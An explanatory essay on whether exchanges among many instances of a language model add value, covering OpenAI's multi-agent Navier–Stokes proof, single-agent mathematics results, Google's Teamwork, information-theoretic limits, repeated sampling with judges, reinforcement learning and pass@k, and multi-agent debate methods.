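The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and stated it in four versions. In versions A and B the motion always stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

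According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the run went as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's staff set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model that was still in training.
2. Staff divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received A and B and others received C and D. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
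3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, can develop a singularity even when no outside force acts on the fluid.
4. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
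5. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and they prompted the groups again with these.
6. About 88 hours after the first launch, a group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts proved version C, and with it version D.
7. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent a further 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

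The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The hard part was making the speed grow without limit while keeping the outside force smooth. This requires several terms in the equations to become enormous and still cancel almost exactly.

Agents in the same group wrote to one another directly, while OpenAI's staff decided what to pass between groups and when. Most groups therefore worked apart for a while before they learned what the others had found, which probably kept them from all following the same early idea. The agents also had a definite problem to solve and could draw on the mathematical literature and the results of their own code, so the run was not a closed loop like the free conversations that collapse.

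### How often the agents wrote to one another

In the work on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. That comes to

130,000,000,000 / 2,700,000 ≈ 48,000 tokens per message

OpenAI gives no average length for the messages. If they averaged 500 tokens, they made up about 1 per cent of the output, and at 5,000 tokens, about 10 per cent. Either way, most of the output was private work such as reasoning, drafts and code. In Du and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the program showed every answer to the other instances before the next round. The Navier–Stokes run also averaged more tokens between messages than Gemini could use for thinking in a whole call in Huang and Yang's Olympiad procedure.

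The agents on the other problems messaged each other even less often relative to their output. Agents on all the problems sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens. Subtracting the Navier–Stokes work leaves 2.2 million messages and 170 billion tokens, or about 77,000 tokens per message. Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent about 1.6 times as many messages per token. Perhaps larger groups had more to coordinate, or the shared Euler solution gave them more to discuss, but the difference doesn't show that the extra messages helped.

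Messages can be a small share of the agents' output and still require a lot of reading. If each of the 2.7 million messages had 500 tokens and reached 100 agents, the agents would have read 135 billion tokens of messages, slightly more than they wrote in total. Even one short message with a correct intermediate result, or with the reason an approach cannot work, could save thousands of agents from repeating the same work.

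The run cost several million dollars, according to an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On his blog, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

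### Hundreds of results from single agents

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

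These results also took far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average as the computing equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, per result. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion tokens, which is 6,500 to 130,000 times as many. Even if all 4,000 problems had taken 20 million tokens each, the total would have been 80 billion.

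By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results.

Some of the papers contained errors. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. These papers were only a small part of the release, so they do not change the conclusion that one agent can produce new results.

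One of the most important results, about the Riemann zeta function, may be an exception to the single-agent pattern. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In a 199-page paper with a Lean proof, the model showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before excluded a whole strip of possible positions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. OpenAI notes in the repository that the result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more than three hours of compute, but one agent running for longer could have used that compute as easily as a group.

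A "single agent" does not always work from scratch. The release also includes a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If the agent received those results from separate runs, it used other instances' work, which counts as communication under the definition in *PACE*. But the agent would have read finished results rather than taken part in a conversation.

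The October release followed earlier results. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an earlier internal model, including a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about which groups certain algebras can distinguish. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of a smaller model. By 21 September, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

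New mathematics therefore does not require a group of instances, but groups may still help with problems that one agent cannot solve. About ten in eleven of the October problems led to no published result, and OpenAI has not reported giving the same problems to communicating groups. It also has not reported how single agents did on Navier–Stokes. Comparing the two releases means comparing one very hard problem with hundreds that a single agent happened to solve.

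### Groups built by Google

Google designed its Teamwork framework to let agents collaborate and criticise one another's work for hours or days. Google (2026) reported in August that Teamwork, running on the model Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They included Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, for which the agents wrote proofs of more than 40 pages and checked them in Lean. Others concerned optimisation methods and ways to store a language model's weights with fewer digits.

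The same system wrote a simulator of a computer processor. The simulated processor could start a small operating system, and its timing differed from that of real hardware by 0.71 per cent. The agents could therefore test their work against an exact standard, as they could with Lean. Teamwork also scored 71 per cent on TCSBench, a test in theoretical computer science, but Google gives no score for a single instance of Gemini 3.7 Flash for comparison.

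*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes an earlier Google system that tried the same idea in biology. Instances of Gemini 2.0 search the literature and propose hypotheses. Other instances criticise these and compare them in pairs, using simulated debates for the most promising ones. Further instances then revise and combine the winners. In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose which ones to try, and several of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

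In another test, the system had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. Its leading explanation matched what a research team had already found by experiment but had not yet published. The system reached the idea without access to the team's work, but the idea was not new to the world.

A laboratory experiment is a strong external check, but these experiments tested the whole system's output. They cannot show whether the debates improved the hypotheses, or whether the literature search and the specialists' choices would have led to equally good ones without them.

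### What else could explain the results

In each of these runs, several things besides the exchange between instances could have produced the result, most obviously the model itself. During the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI replaced the model with a better version, so the agents that finished the proof were more capable than those that began it. Such improvements can matter a great deal even within a few days. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model that was still in training on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions the problem-setters had not published. The researcher James Lee recalls in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the model at first solved two of the problems and, as its training continued, at least three more.

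First Proof also involved a dialogue, and it illustrates the attribution problem. OpenAI's staff passed work back and forth between the new model and ChatGPT, which checked proofs and improved their format and style. But staff also suggested approaches that had looked promising in earlier attempts, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI wrote that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". It judged that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It had also thought its proof of problem 2 was right, until the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced it otherwise. Nobody can tell from the outcome how many of the five depended on ChatGPT's checks.

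The wording of a prompt can matter too. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, after OpenAI told it not to give up. In the Navier–Stokes run, staff prompted some groups to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, which ensured that some of them were working in the right direction. This division of labour requires no messages between agents.

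The run also depended on human judgement in other ways. OpenAI started it because of a rumour that someone else had succeeded, and staff decided where to concentrate their resources after the Euler result. Willison compares the rumour's effect to computer security, where just hearing that a flaw may exist can help others find it. Knowing that a problem has a solution justifies spending far more on the search.

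The central ideas also came partly from outside. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relies heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had learned to build a singularity by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was no longer smooth, so their result fell short of what the Millennium problem requires. The agents overcame this obstacle. They could read a stored copy of the internet, so they did not need to invent the layering approach in conversation.

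Another team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had followed a similar path, working for most of a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean proof that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, the models' weights may already have contained part of the solution.

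Scientific American reports that Bubeck told reporters the agents' Euler proof used entirely different methods from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while the agents' Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. The Navier–Stokes proof may therefore owe little mathematically to the Euler proof that staff had shared with the agents. The Euler result may have mattered mainly because it persuaded OpenAI to move agents to Navier–Stokes.

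### Many attempts or combined work

Even with the model, tools and prompts held constant, a large group can succeed by making many attempts, without any exchange between instances. It can also succeed by combining partial results, which does require exchange.

Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof by itself. If 10,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

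1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So the group would succeed 63 per cent of the time without sending any messages. Lean can pick out the one correct proof among thousands of wrong ones, so the group doesn't need a majority vote. A single success by a group of this size is therefore weak evidence that its messages mattered.

Now suppose that the proof has three parts, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given part. One agent finds all three with a probability of one in a million. Among 10,000 agents that work independently, the chance that any of them has the whole proof is only about 1 per cent:

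1 − (1 − 0.01³)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

But about 100 agents will have found each part. If they can share the parts and recognise which ones are correct, the group is almost certain to complete the proof.

This second case may explain how communication could help with a long proof even though it adds so little on benchmark questions. A multiple-choice question rarely has parts that different instances can find separately. However, the example favours communication by assuming that agents recognise useful parts and that wrong parts do not also spread. It also treats the agents' attempts as independent, although agents with the same weights are likely to get stuck in the same places.

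We cannot tell from the published figures which case is closer to what happened. OpenAI's description of the run fits the second better, since staff collected insights from several groups and the group that succeeded had received them. But people running a search will pass on whatever looks useful, even if the search doesn't need it. A record of which agent first found each step of the proof would be stronger evidence. If the steps came from agents in different groups, some exchange was necessary for that proof. If one agent found nearly all of them after reading little of the others' work, the rest of the group mostly provided extra attempts.

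### A comparison that would isolate exchange

To measure the contribution of exchange, researchers would have to give the same open problems to agents that differ only in what they can read from one another. They would keep one version of the model throughout, with the same tools and prompts, and no staff would intervene once a run had begun. Each condition would have the same total budget of tokens, including those spent on reading. Four conditions would be enough:

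| Condition | What each agent can read |
|---|---|
| One agent | Its own work, with the whole budget to itself |
| Separate agents | Its own work, plus regular summaries of that work |
| Shared summaries | Its own work, plus regular summaries of everyone's work |
| Free messages | Its own work, plus any message from the group |

Comparing separate agents with shared summaries would show what an agent gains from others' findings. The separate agents also receive summaries, of their own work, because stopping to take stock might help by itself. Many of Hao and colleagues' instances changed their answers when asked again without seeing any peers. Comparing shared summaries with free messages would show whether conversation adds anything beyond occasional summaries. Comparing one agent with separate agents would show whether the budget is better used on one long attempt or many short ones.

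The problems should have no known solution, and people should write each one in Lean beforehand and confirm that the Lean version matches the problem as mathematicians understand it. A run would then succeed only if it produced a proof that Lean accepts. The number of problems solved matters more than any single success, because one run on one famous problem could succeed or fail by chance.

A test of this kind need not cost more than the Navier–Stokes run. Suppose separate agents solve 9 per cent of the problems, roughly the share that led to results in October, and communicating agents solve 15 per cent. By standard formulas, the test would need about 460 problems per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Leech and colleagues estimate $100 to $1,000 per attempt, so two conditions would cost about $90,000 to $900,000. Each group would have only a handful of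 agents on such a budget, so the results would not settle whether 10,000 agents benefit from messages on a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes, where every run costs millions and gives only one success or failure.

Researchers also can't simply repeat the Navier–Stokes run with the messages turned off, because the proof is now public. Newer models may learn it in training, and agents can find it online. A fair repeat would need the model versions OpenAI used in early September, which only OpenAI could provide, and a copy of the internet from before the announcement.

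## What can repeated prompting add if the model does not change?

A model that talks to itself can work out results that follow from what it already knows, even though it receives nothing from outside. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes precise the argument that a model can't gain anything new without outside input, but it limits only what the model can learn about the world.

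### What the inequality rules out

The theorem concerns mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

summed over all pairs of values. It is 0 bits if X and Y are independent, and 1 bit if X is a fair coin toss and Y always reveals the result. Suppose that X, Y and Z form a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y. Then

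I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, a witness who reports a coin toss correctly 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about it. If a second person hears only the report and passes it on, also with 90 per cent accuracy, the retelling is right 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. The retelling cannot carry more than 0.53 bits, however skilful the second person is.

In a closed loop, X is a fact about the world, Y is the weights together with the opening prompt, and Z is the transcript. The random draws of tokens add variety but have no connection with X. If the weights and the prompt contain no information about who won a recent election, the transcript won't either, even after a thousand rounds of debate. An instance may still guess the winner's name by luck. A single web search breaks the chain, because the transcript then also depends on the election through the search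 result.

In mathematics, however, a loop that derives a new theorem from known axioms does not violate the inequality, because the axioms already determine whether the theorem follows, even before anyone finds a proof. Similarly, 8,051 is the product of only one pair of primes, 83 and 97, so in information theory anyone who has the product already has complete information about the primes. Finding them still takes work, and the work grows quickly with the length of the number.

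The inequality implies that if each message depends only on the one before, later messages can lose information about the opening but cannot regain it. This does not mean that the conversation must become less varied. You can't tell the original order of a well-shuffled pack of cards, but the pack is as varied as before. Kong and colleagues therefore treat the inequality as an analogy for the collapse they observed, not as proof that collapse is unavoidable.

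### Information for a reasoner with limited time

Standard information theory ignores the cost of computation, which is why the factors of 8,051 count as known. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that includes this cost. They consider every program P that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (expected value of log₂ 1/P(X))

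The second term is the number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which is the structure that an observer with this much time can learn from it. Its second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that looks random to that observer.

By this measure, calculation alone can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. An observer with unlimited time could trace the sequence back to the seed and would find no more information in the sequence than in the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of the sequence looks random to an observer with realistic limits on time. However, this new information is noise, and its epiplexity stays close to zero.

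Other calculations produce structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Each model was given a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced a periodic pattern, which the model soon learned completely. Rule 30 produced noise, and the model made no progress. Under rule 54 the model kept improving as training continued, and the epiplexity was high. The results differed even though the three rules are almost equally simple and took the same amount of computing. A verbatim loop resembles the output of rule 15, and the gibberish that Phi-4 wrote at a temperature of 2 resembles the output of rule 30.

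Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess take up very little space, but AlphaZero's weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. It is a clear example of a closed system that produced knowledge, but it changed its weights as it played, and the rules determined who had won each game. Two instances in a free conversation don't change their weights, and they have no comparable rule for judging the result. Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model can learn from data, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

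### Many attempts and one judge

The simplest way to get a rare result from a fixed model is to ask many times and check the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that N attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. A perfect checker, such as Lean for a formal proof, will find it. If the checker is instead another instance of the model that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, it will accept about 3 right answers and 30 wrong ones on average, so only 9 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. Ten times as many attempts would yield about 30 right answers and 300 wrong ones, leaving that share unchanged.

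Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. If a judge accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, and a program submits one accepted answer at random, that answer is right with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = pτ and s = pτ + (1 − p)f

The first factor is the share of right answers among those the judge accepts, and no number of attempts can raise the result above it. The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts any answer, which approaches 1 as the attempts increase. In the example, the first factor limits the result to 9 per cent. Raising that limit to 50 per cent would require a judge that accepts only about one wrong answer in 1,000, equal to the success rate. If successes were rarer, the judge would have to be more accurate to reach the same limit.

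A second judge with independent errors would cut the expected number of wrong answers accepted, out of 2,997, to about 0.3, and 91 per cent of the accepted answers would be right. But if half of the wrong answers that the first judge accepts would get past every judge, 15 of them remain however many judges the program uses, and 17 per cent of the accepted answers are right. Real judges do share errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote among judges lowered the ceiling on that test because it raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. It did not lower the ceiling on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

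The formula for N attempts also assumes that every problem has the same success rate, but some problems are harder than others. Llama 3 8B solves problems from the MATH collection in 27 per cent of attempts on average. Iyengar reports that ten attempts solve 61 per cent of the problems, rather than the 96 per cent the formula gives, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. With many more attempts, the model produces at least one right answer for 98 per cent of the problems. The success rate of a majority vote stays near 43 per cent, because the vote cannot pick out a right answer that appears only rarely.

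In programming, tests can check answers better than a vote can. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repair reported faults in real software and ran tests on each repair. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults when it had one attempt at each, and 56 per cent were fixed by at least one attempt when it had 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 per cent. The model made each attempt without seeing the others, so the gain came entirely from repeated attempts and testing.

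Even software tests can miss bugs, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows how this can make extra attempts harmful. The model solves easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard ones, where the first program to pass the tests is more likely to be wrong. When accepting a wrong program does harm, additional attempts soon become less useful and can do more harm than good.

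### Keeping the steps that work

In repeated sampling, each attempt starts from scratch, but in a conversation the model can build on earlier results. Suppose the success rate is 0.001 because a proof has three steps and the model finds each with probability 0.1. If the model writes a complete proof each time, it needs 1,000 attempts on average. If a perfect checker instead tests each step, and the program adds only correct steps to the context before prompting for the next, the model needs about 10 attempts per step, or 30 in all.

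Checking each step also makes a fallible judge more useful. If the judge accepts every right step and 1 per cent of wrong ones, an accepted step is right with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.92

All three accepted steps are then right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the same judge sees only complete proofs. Right answers are much more common among candidates for a single step, so the wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake are less likely to outnumber them.

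Iteration can therefore add something that simple repetition does not, even with fixed weights, because each accepted step changes the context and makes a complete proof more likely than it was at the start. However, the example is favourable because it assumes that the judge is as accurate on one step as on a whole proof, and that a correct step never leads to a dead end. Many tasks also have no steps that anyone can check before the work is finished.

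### Choosing what the model already prefers

A model can also use its own probabilities to improve its answers without any external check. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening. A sharpened model gives most of its probability to the answers that the original model rates highest.

Repeated prompting can help because a program that writes one token at a time may miss the complete answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose an answer begins with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.30. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A program that always takes the most likely next token starts with A and never finds the most likely answer. Huang and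 colleagues call such an answer "hidden knowledge", because the model can easily compute its probability once it is written down but may have great difficulty finding it.

They tested this with seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. This often beat taking the most likely token at each step. Training a model on the selected answers also worked, and it removed the need to draw 50 answers each time.

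The number of draws depends on how often the best answer appears. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the highest-rated answer)

If that answer has a probability of 0.001 for every prompt, C is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only draws answers and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of draws proportional to C. Training methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

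Sharpening raises accuracy only if the answers a model rates highest tend to be right. If the model has learned a common misconception, sharpening makes it repeat the misconception more often. The method is also a poor fit for open-ended conversation, since a similar way of selecting outputs made Wang and colleagues' chains of paraphrases more likely to cycle.

### Does training extend a model's reach?

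Some researchers suspect that even reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model, meaning that it shifts probability among answers the model could already give. In the kind of reinforcement learning they have in mind, a model attempts problems that a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If this training only sharpens the model, then the original model would find everything the trained one can, given enough attempts.

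In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it.

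An example with two problems shows how both can be true. Before training, a model solves the first problem in 20 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. The average success rate of a single attempt rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

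By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions, which researchers call distillation, raised pass@k clearly above the original model's level for both small and large k. This fits the data-processing inequality, since the stronger model's solutions come from outside the original model.

One reply is that the original models sometimes reached the right answer by luck. When a contest problem has a short numerical answer, a model that makes many attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. On this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5 32B beat the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for luck by reading solutions to problems that the models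 rarely solved. The original model solved 25 of the hardest school problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used correct reasoning. However, their checks covered only a few dozen problems, so luck could matter more on others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling average can hide real gains. They took problems that a model with 7 billion weights had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. The average still fell, because the model lost a larger number of problems that it had been able to solve before. They blame the choice of training problems. In standard training the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one is right, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success already, since

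1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

Further training on such a problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult tests. Because every attempt was wrong, training could only make those wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for every other answer. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on a 2025 contest from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of 30, but made almost no difference on three other tests.

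Later work has not settled the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern as Yue and colleagues in Qwen3 14B, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions. Trained models recalled more facts when given up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that training mainly made facts the models already held easier to retrieve. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability, so some of the gain may come from the teacher.

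The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also cites researchers who argue that the sceptics trained models too briefly and on too narrow a range of tasks. It concludes that training mostly improves a model's performance on problems it can already solve, but may produce new abilities on problems slightly too hard for it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reach". A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a score of zero does not show that the model cannot solve it. Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. "Out of reach" can therefore only mean out of reach within a given number of attempts. Training that raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in a thousand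 makes a problem solvable in practice, even if the original model could have solved it in theory.

### Searching for ideas in the background

All these methods start from a problem that somebody has posed. In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposes a loop that looks for ideas nobody has asked for:

1. A program picks two pieces of text at random from a store of notes or documents.
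2. A generator, which is one instance of a model, looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A critic, another instance, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other material.

This loop avoids one cause of collapse because each round starts from a new pair of texts instead of the last message. The number of possible pairs also grows as it runs, since each saved idea can be paired with everything already in the store. But most pairs produce nothing useful, so the loop is expensive. Gwern roughly guesses, based on how much background thinking people might do, that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use.

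A weak critic may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. A store of 10,000 notes contains about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million yields a valuable idea, there are about 50 to find. A critic that accepts all 50 but also 1 per cent of the rest would add about 500,000 worthless ideas to the store, and later rounds would build on the worthless ones too. Gwern recognises this danger and asks whether an outside judge should review ideas before the program saves them. The results of *TASTE* suggest that current critics may be far too unreliable for this kind of search.

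Gwern's essay, which reports no experiment, started from the premise that language models had never made a real breakthrough. Gwern suggested that one reason might be that models with fixed weights are "amnesiacs" that cannot learn from experience. The premise is now out of date. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can produce new results on problems people give them, though not that a model left to itself would find a question worth asking.

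### What remains when the conversation ends

Gwern's point about amnesia applies to anything a model works out in a conversation. A proof step or a corrected mistake exists only in the context, and a new conversation starts without it. A program can save it and add it to later prompts, as Gwern's loop does, but then the model has to read it again on every later call.

Training can make the gain permanent. Suppose a model needs 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of solving a problem, and training on checked solutions raises its success rate on similar problems from 0.001 to 0.1. It then needs only 29 attempts for the same chance. Over 1,000 problems, that is 29,000 attempts instead of 3 million, which may easily save more computation than the training takes. For a handful of problems, searching and saving the results is likely to take less computation than training.

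The quality of the check matters even more in training than in search. If the judge that accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers had chosen the training examples, ten out of every eleven would be wrong, and the model would learn from them. Errors learned this way are much harder to remove from the weights than from written notes, where a person who spots them can delete them. Training with an external check can add information that the model never had. For example, running a program shows how a real computer responds to it, so a model that trains on the results is no longer in a closed loop.

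Yue and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on its own successes may remove rare solutions while making common ones more reliable. Developers who do this also have reason to keep the earlier version for problems that the new one cannot solve.

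## Which arrangements make an exchange worth its cost?

A plain debate among copies of one model rarely beats a majority vote, as the martingale theorem would suggest. Some researchers have improved on plain debate by varying the first answers or giving more weight to answers that are probably right. Others save tokens by skipping the exchange when a single answer looks reliable. On longer tasks, the value of an exchange depends most on whether the work divides into separate parts.

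### More varied first answers

A debate is unlikely to end with the right answer if no instance proposes it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, therefore had a model write ten answers to each question, then used the five that differed most as the starting answers for a debate among five instances. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B and from 74 to 90 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.

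Raising the temperature did not have this effect. When Zhu and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.2, the average number of different answers in five attempts by Qwen went from 1.45 to 1.42, and accuracy fell by 2 points. Qwen often gave the same answer in another language.

Choosing answers for variety also discards information about how common each one was. Suppose six of the ten answers are right, two share an error, and the last two each have a different error. A vote over all ten picks the right answer. The varied set of five has one copy of each of the four distinct answers plus one repeat, so the right answer appears only once or twice. The instances then have to identify it by its reasoning.

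Zhu and colleagues prove that a varied start helps, but they assume that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to end correctly. This assumption may fail on easy questions, where most additional answers are wrong. On MMLU, debates with a varied start scored about 2 points below a simple vote with both models, though they scored higher than the vote on four of the other five tests.

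### Confidence that tracks correctness

Zhu and colleagues also had each instance state its confidence in its answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Where the model of Choi and colleagues adds 1 to an answer's count, Zhu and colleagues add the peer's confidence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an instance has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and reads one answer from a peer that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the peer's confidence is 0.8 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, the expected new belief in the right answer is

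0.6 × 3.8/5.8 + 0.4 × 3/5.4 = 0.615

The belief started at 0.6, so it rises on average. If the peer is equally confident in right and wrong answers, the expected belief stays at 0.6. If the two confidence values are swapped, so that the peer is more confident when it is wrong, the expected belief falls to 0.585.

Models need training before their stated confidence is much use. On hard questions, Qwen gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 58 per cent of the time before training and 75 per cent after. Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to use one another's confidence when revising their answers. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six sets of questions.

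| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start and confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

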